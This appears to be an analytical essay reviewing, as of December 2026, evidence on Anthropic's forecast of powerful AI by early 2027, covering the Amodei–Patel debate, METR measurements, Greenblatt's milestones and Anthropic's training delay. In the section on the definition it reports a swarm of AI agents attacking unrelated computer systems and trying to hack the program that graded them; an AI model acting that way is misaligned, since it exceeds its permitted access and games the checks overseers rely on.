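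- the complexity of chaotic systems, which even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead;
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- the laws of physics.

He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for its cells to grow may gain little from more intelligence. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

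Amodei applies the list to what happens after powerful AI exists, but part of it could also apply before then. He wrote that intelligent agents have to interact with the world "in order to accomplish things and also to learn". If models need months of practice with real clients and colleagues to master some jobs, the slow pace of the world would delay powerful AI as well as the cures it might discover.

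### Whether slow adoption hides missing abilities

Amodei also expects diffusion through firms to take time. Patel calls this "cope", slang for a comforting excuse.

In February 2026 Patel argued that firms should find it easier to take on an AI than to hire a person, because an AI can read a company's entire Slack history in minutes and share what it learns with its copies. An employer who has vetted one copy can also take on more without the usual risk of a bad hire. Yet companies still hire people and pay them some $50 trillion a year in wages. Patel concluded that the models can't yet do the work.

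Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code. It is easy to install, but startups adopt it many months before large enterprises do. In a large firm, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives have to justify the cost and then plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers. Since startups and large firms get the same product, missing capabilities can't explain the whole difference.

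This reply accounts well for a lag of months between firms, but not for jobs that no firm has managed to hand over to AI. The two men hardly disagree about those jobs. Amodei said he doesn't believe "we're basically at AGI", and that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it.

### The price of being a year early

Finally, Patel challenged Anthropic's spending, asking why the company doesn't buy as much computing power as it can if Amodei really expects a country of geniuses within a few years.

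Amodei answered with simplified figures. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and then to nearly $10 billion in 2025. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order computing for 2027 now. A five-year commitment to $1 trillion of computing a year would total $5 trillion.

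| Growth from $10 billion | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | none |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but one year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Because even the $800 billion case would mean bankruptcy, Amodei accepts that Anthropic may not be able to serve all its customers if growth continues at the full rate.

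His caution is compatible with short timelines, because someone who gave tenfold growth an 80% chance would still be foolish to place an order that would ruin the company the other 20% of the time. But it means he isn't close to certain of the schedule.

Amodei blamed most of the uncertainty on diffusion. Patel objected that real geniuses wouldn't have to wait for JPMorgan or Moderna to hire them, because they could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei replied that going from $300 billion of computing a year to $1 trillion might not bring much more benefit. He then said that if the country of geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, "you go bankrupt". This risk depends on when powerful AI arrives, whatever the speed of diffusion.

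He also pointed out that the whole industry is building on the scale his forecast implies. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and roughly triple that each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

Patel suggested that Amodei's caution would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei said that wasn't his view and that he could hardly imagine the industry failing to reach trillions before 2030. In the slowest case he found plausible, powerful AI arrives in 2028 and the trillions follow two years later. He had been much less certain earlier in the same conversation, when his hunch was that powerful AI had a 50/50 chance of arriving within one to three years.

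## How the forecasts and arguments stand in December 2026

The window for powerful AI in Anthropic's March 2025 forecast opened in October 2026 and runs to the end of April 2027, so it is too early to say whether the forecast was right. In November 2025, writing for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt worked out what powerful AI would need to be able to do and what people should see during 2026 if it was on schedule.

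### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt takes Amodei's description to mean that powerful AI could do all or nearly all of the following without human help:

1. AI research and development, at a pace at least comparable to what people achieve;
2. the scientific research that a company or laboratory can do remotely, in most relevant fields;
3. the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

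He will call the forecast clearly false if AIs obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, two months after he thinks "early 2027" ends. He thinks the first is the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

Greenblatt's 6% estimate came from extrapolating trends, not from an argument that models lacked some essential ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and compares the results with how long human experts need. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If the trend up to late 2025 continued, the longest time horizon would reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, or three hours if the model had to succeed 80% of the time. To replace research engineers, a model would have to work reliably on projects that take many months. Greenblatt also expected many small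 remaining gaps in models' skills, rather than one large one, to delay full automation, which is a bottleneck argument of a sort.

Anthropic had published no milestones for 2026, so he derived some. He compressed the scenario *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length so that powerful AI arrives in March 2027.

| Month | Speed of research engineers with AI | Company engineering tasks AIs usually complete |
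|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | about 1.5 hours long |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | many months |
| December 2026 | AIs do virtually all the engineering | virtually all |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the row for March. Even if the forecast in the June row had come true on time, he would have raised his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to only about 15%.

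### How long AIs can work alone

The task lengths looked roughly on schedule in early spring. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January a best time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year. The record then was about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's test contained so few tasks of that length. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own engineering tasks, which gives six hours, a little less than the working day in his March row.

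He published his own update that spring, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). He had badly underestimated AIs on software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. He now thought their time horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years, perhaps 20 times what METR's test showed, when he had expected about four times. The AI writes tests and keeps improving its program against them. If it makes a mistake, a test fails and it tries again, so poor decisions slow the project but seldom ruin it. On two very large projects, AIs running in a setup he had written did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work, though the code quality was low. He raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

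The same AIs did much less well where they could not check their own work so easily. When Greenblatt asked them to improve something in AI research that people had already optimized well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue. He thought their taste and judgment were improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. He also thought that, at the current rate, AIs would take at least several more years to use expensive experiments as efficiently as the best researchers do.

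By November METR had rebuilt its test. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new test has longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one such task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

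### How much AI speeds up the work

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. For its 2025 paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR had 16 developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

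According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later METR study found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Amodei's February 2026 guess of a 15 to 20% speedup, up from 5% six months earlier, is in the same range. It is well below the 1.8 in Greenblatt's table for March, but if Amodei meant the company's work as a whole, its engineers would have sped up by more than 15 to 20%.

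Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures, saying on average in an April 2026 survey that AI made them four times as productive. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, on a straightforward reading, this would help Anthropic as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. He said he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed that. His private estimate of the gain in AI research labor was 1.7 times. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three forecasters behind the *Timelines Update*, still estimated that AI made coding only about twice as fast, which was below Greenblatt's milestone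 for June.

Then, for eleven weeks from August to October, a small METR team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data, as Lorica describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public version of the team's report focuses on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the growth rate as 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

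Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't check it.

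Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) goes through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation.

Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power supplied between a third and a half of past progress and grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labor and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the speedup in labor, so labor has to speed up 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra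 thinks the true figure may by now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

If so, the company had passed Greenblatt's September milestone of five. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI alone makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. The same steps, without the allowance for easy ideas running out, then imply that researchers work only 2.2 to 2.7 times as fast. That would put Anthropic behind the June milestone and close to Kokotajlo's August estimate.

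Even the lower figure is somewhat above what Greenblatt expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He underestimated the pace, but that doesn't make Anthropic's date right.

### The definition, clause by clause

Amodei's first requirement for powerful AI is that it be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and his first example is proving unsolved theorems. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in both mathematics and coding.

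Another of Amodei's examples is writing difficult codebases from scratch, and Greenblatt's large projects come close to that. In both cases, a computer can check the result. Amodei's list of fields also includes biology and writing, and the philosophical arguments in METR's test suggest models are still weaker when someone has to judge the quality of the work.

The clause about working through a computer is the furthest from being met. It requires a model to do many things, including directing experiments, more skillfully than the most capable people. Designing an evaluation is a modest example of such work, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. OSWorld tests ordinary desktop tasks, so even a perfect score could not show that a model is better than the best people.

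AIs can work alone for days or weeks on software that is easy to test, but on Greenblatt's AI research problem, where progress depended on good ideas, they managed little more than a week's worth of work at best. Amodei also wanted them to ask for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, shows that copies can cooperate closely, as his definition requires, but a smart employee would have asked before doing what they did.

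That leaves the millions of fast copies, which depend on chips and electricity. None of the critics' arguments concerns this clause.

AI also falls short of Greenblatt's first criterion. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

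Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reach similar dates. They calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%, even on Kokotajlo's assumptions. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, meaning one so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These are among the most aggressive forecasts from outside the companies, and they fit the window Amodei gave in June 2026 better than the one Anthropic gave in 2025.

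### Continual learning in 2026

Patel still considered continual learning unsolved in August. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026), he repeats his argument that notes passed from one session to the next can't replace experience that changes the model itself.

Sholto Douglas's prediction that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 is hard to judge. Claude could already keep notes when he made it, so he must have meant more than that. Cursor's batch updates change a model's weights, but not separately for each customer. By Patel's standard, the prediction was still unfulfilled with less than five months of 2026 left.

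Some of Patel's eight predictions suggest why the ability might spread slowly even after researchers achieve it. A company serves a model cheaply by running thousands of requests through the same weights at once. Patel estimates that the most efficient number of simultaneous requests for a model like DeepSeek V3 is more than 2,400. A large firm with many employees and agents could generate enough requests for its own customized copy, but one person using a personal copy might get less than a hundredth of that efficiency. The problem would be much less serious if a small add-on to the shared weights could hold what the model had learned. Combining what many separate copies have learned into one model may be even harder, though Patel expects researchers to manage it in time.

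He also predicts that safety checks before release will become pointless once a model changes every day, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections. Developers would have to prevent users from training harmful behavior into the model. Amodei had given similar reasons for perhaps leaving continual learning out. Patel expects competition to push developers to include it. The company with the most users would have the fastest-learning model, and customers would hesitate to switch because switching would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new intern.

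If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic's research sped up greatly while models still lacked continual learning, which Patel considers essential. This is good evidence for Amodei's claim that AI can speed up its own development without it. It is weaker evidence about other jobs, since AI research is mostly software, where the codebase serves as a memory. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

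The year's evidence more often points to judgment as the missing capability. Greenblatt found models' judgment weak in his own projects, and METR's staff found the same weakness in evaluations that models designed. Continual learning might help, because people acquire much of their judgment by seeing how their decisions turn out. Greenblatt guessed that taste comes mainly from pre-training or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field. If so, ordinary scaling could improve it, though more slowly than it improves coding.

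### A delay by choice

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He concluded that companies should slow down. Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up from AI was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

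In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic would move the pre-training of its next model from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

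This makes the forecast harder to score. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, Anthropic can say it chose to wait, and critics can say the models weren't good enough anyway. A simple correction is to extend the deadline by the length of the delay. A six-week delay would move Greenblatt's date from the start of July to the middle of August 2027. That probably allows too much time, because researchers can keep improving algorithms and existing models while the new run is on hold. Anthropic's forecast also didn't specify who would build powerful AI, and its own delay doesn't stop OpenAI or Google from building it.

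The correction no longer works if the slowdown spreads. Amodei hopes that pacing might provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A delay that long would push powerful AI well past Greenblatt's deadline even if Anthropic had been right about how fast models could improve. Lifland and colleagues therefore make their 2027 date conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's 2025 forecast had no such condition.
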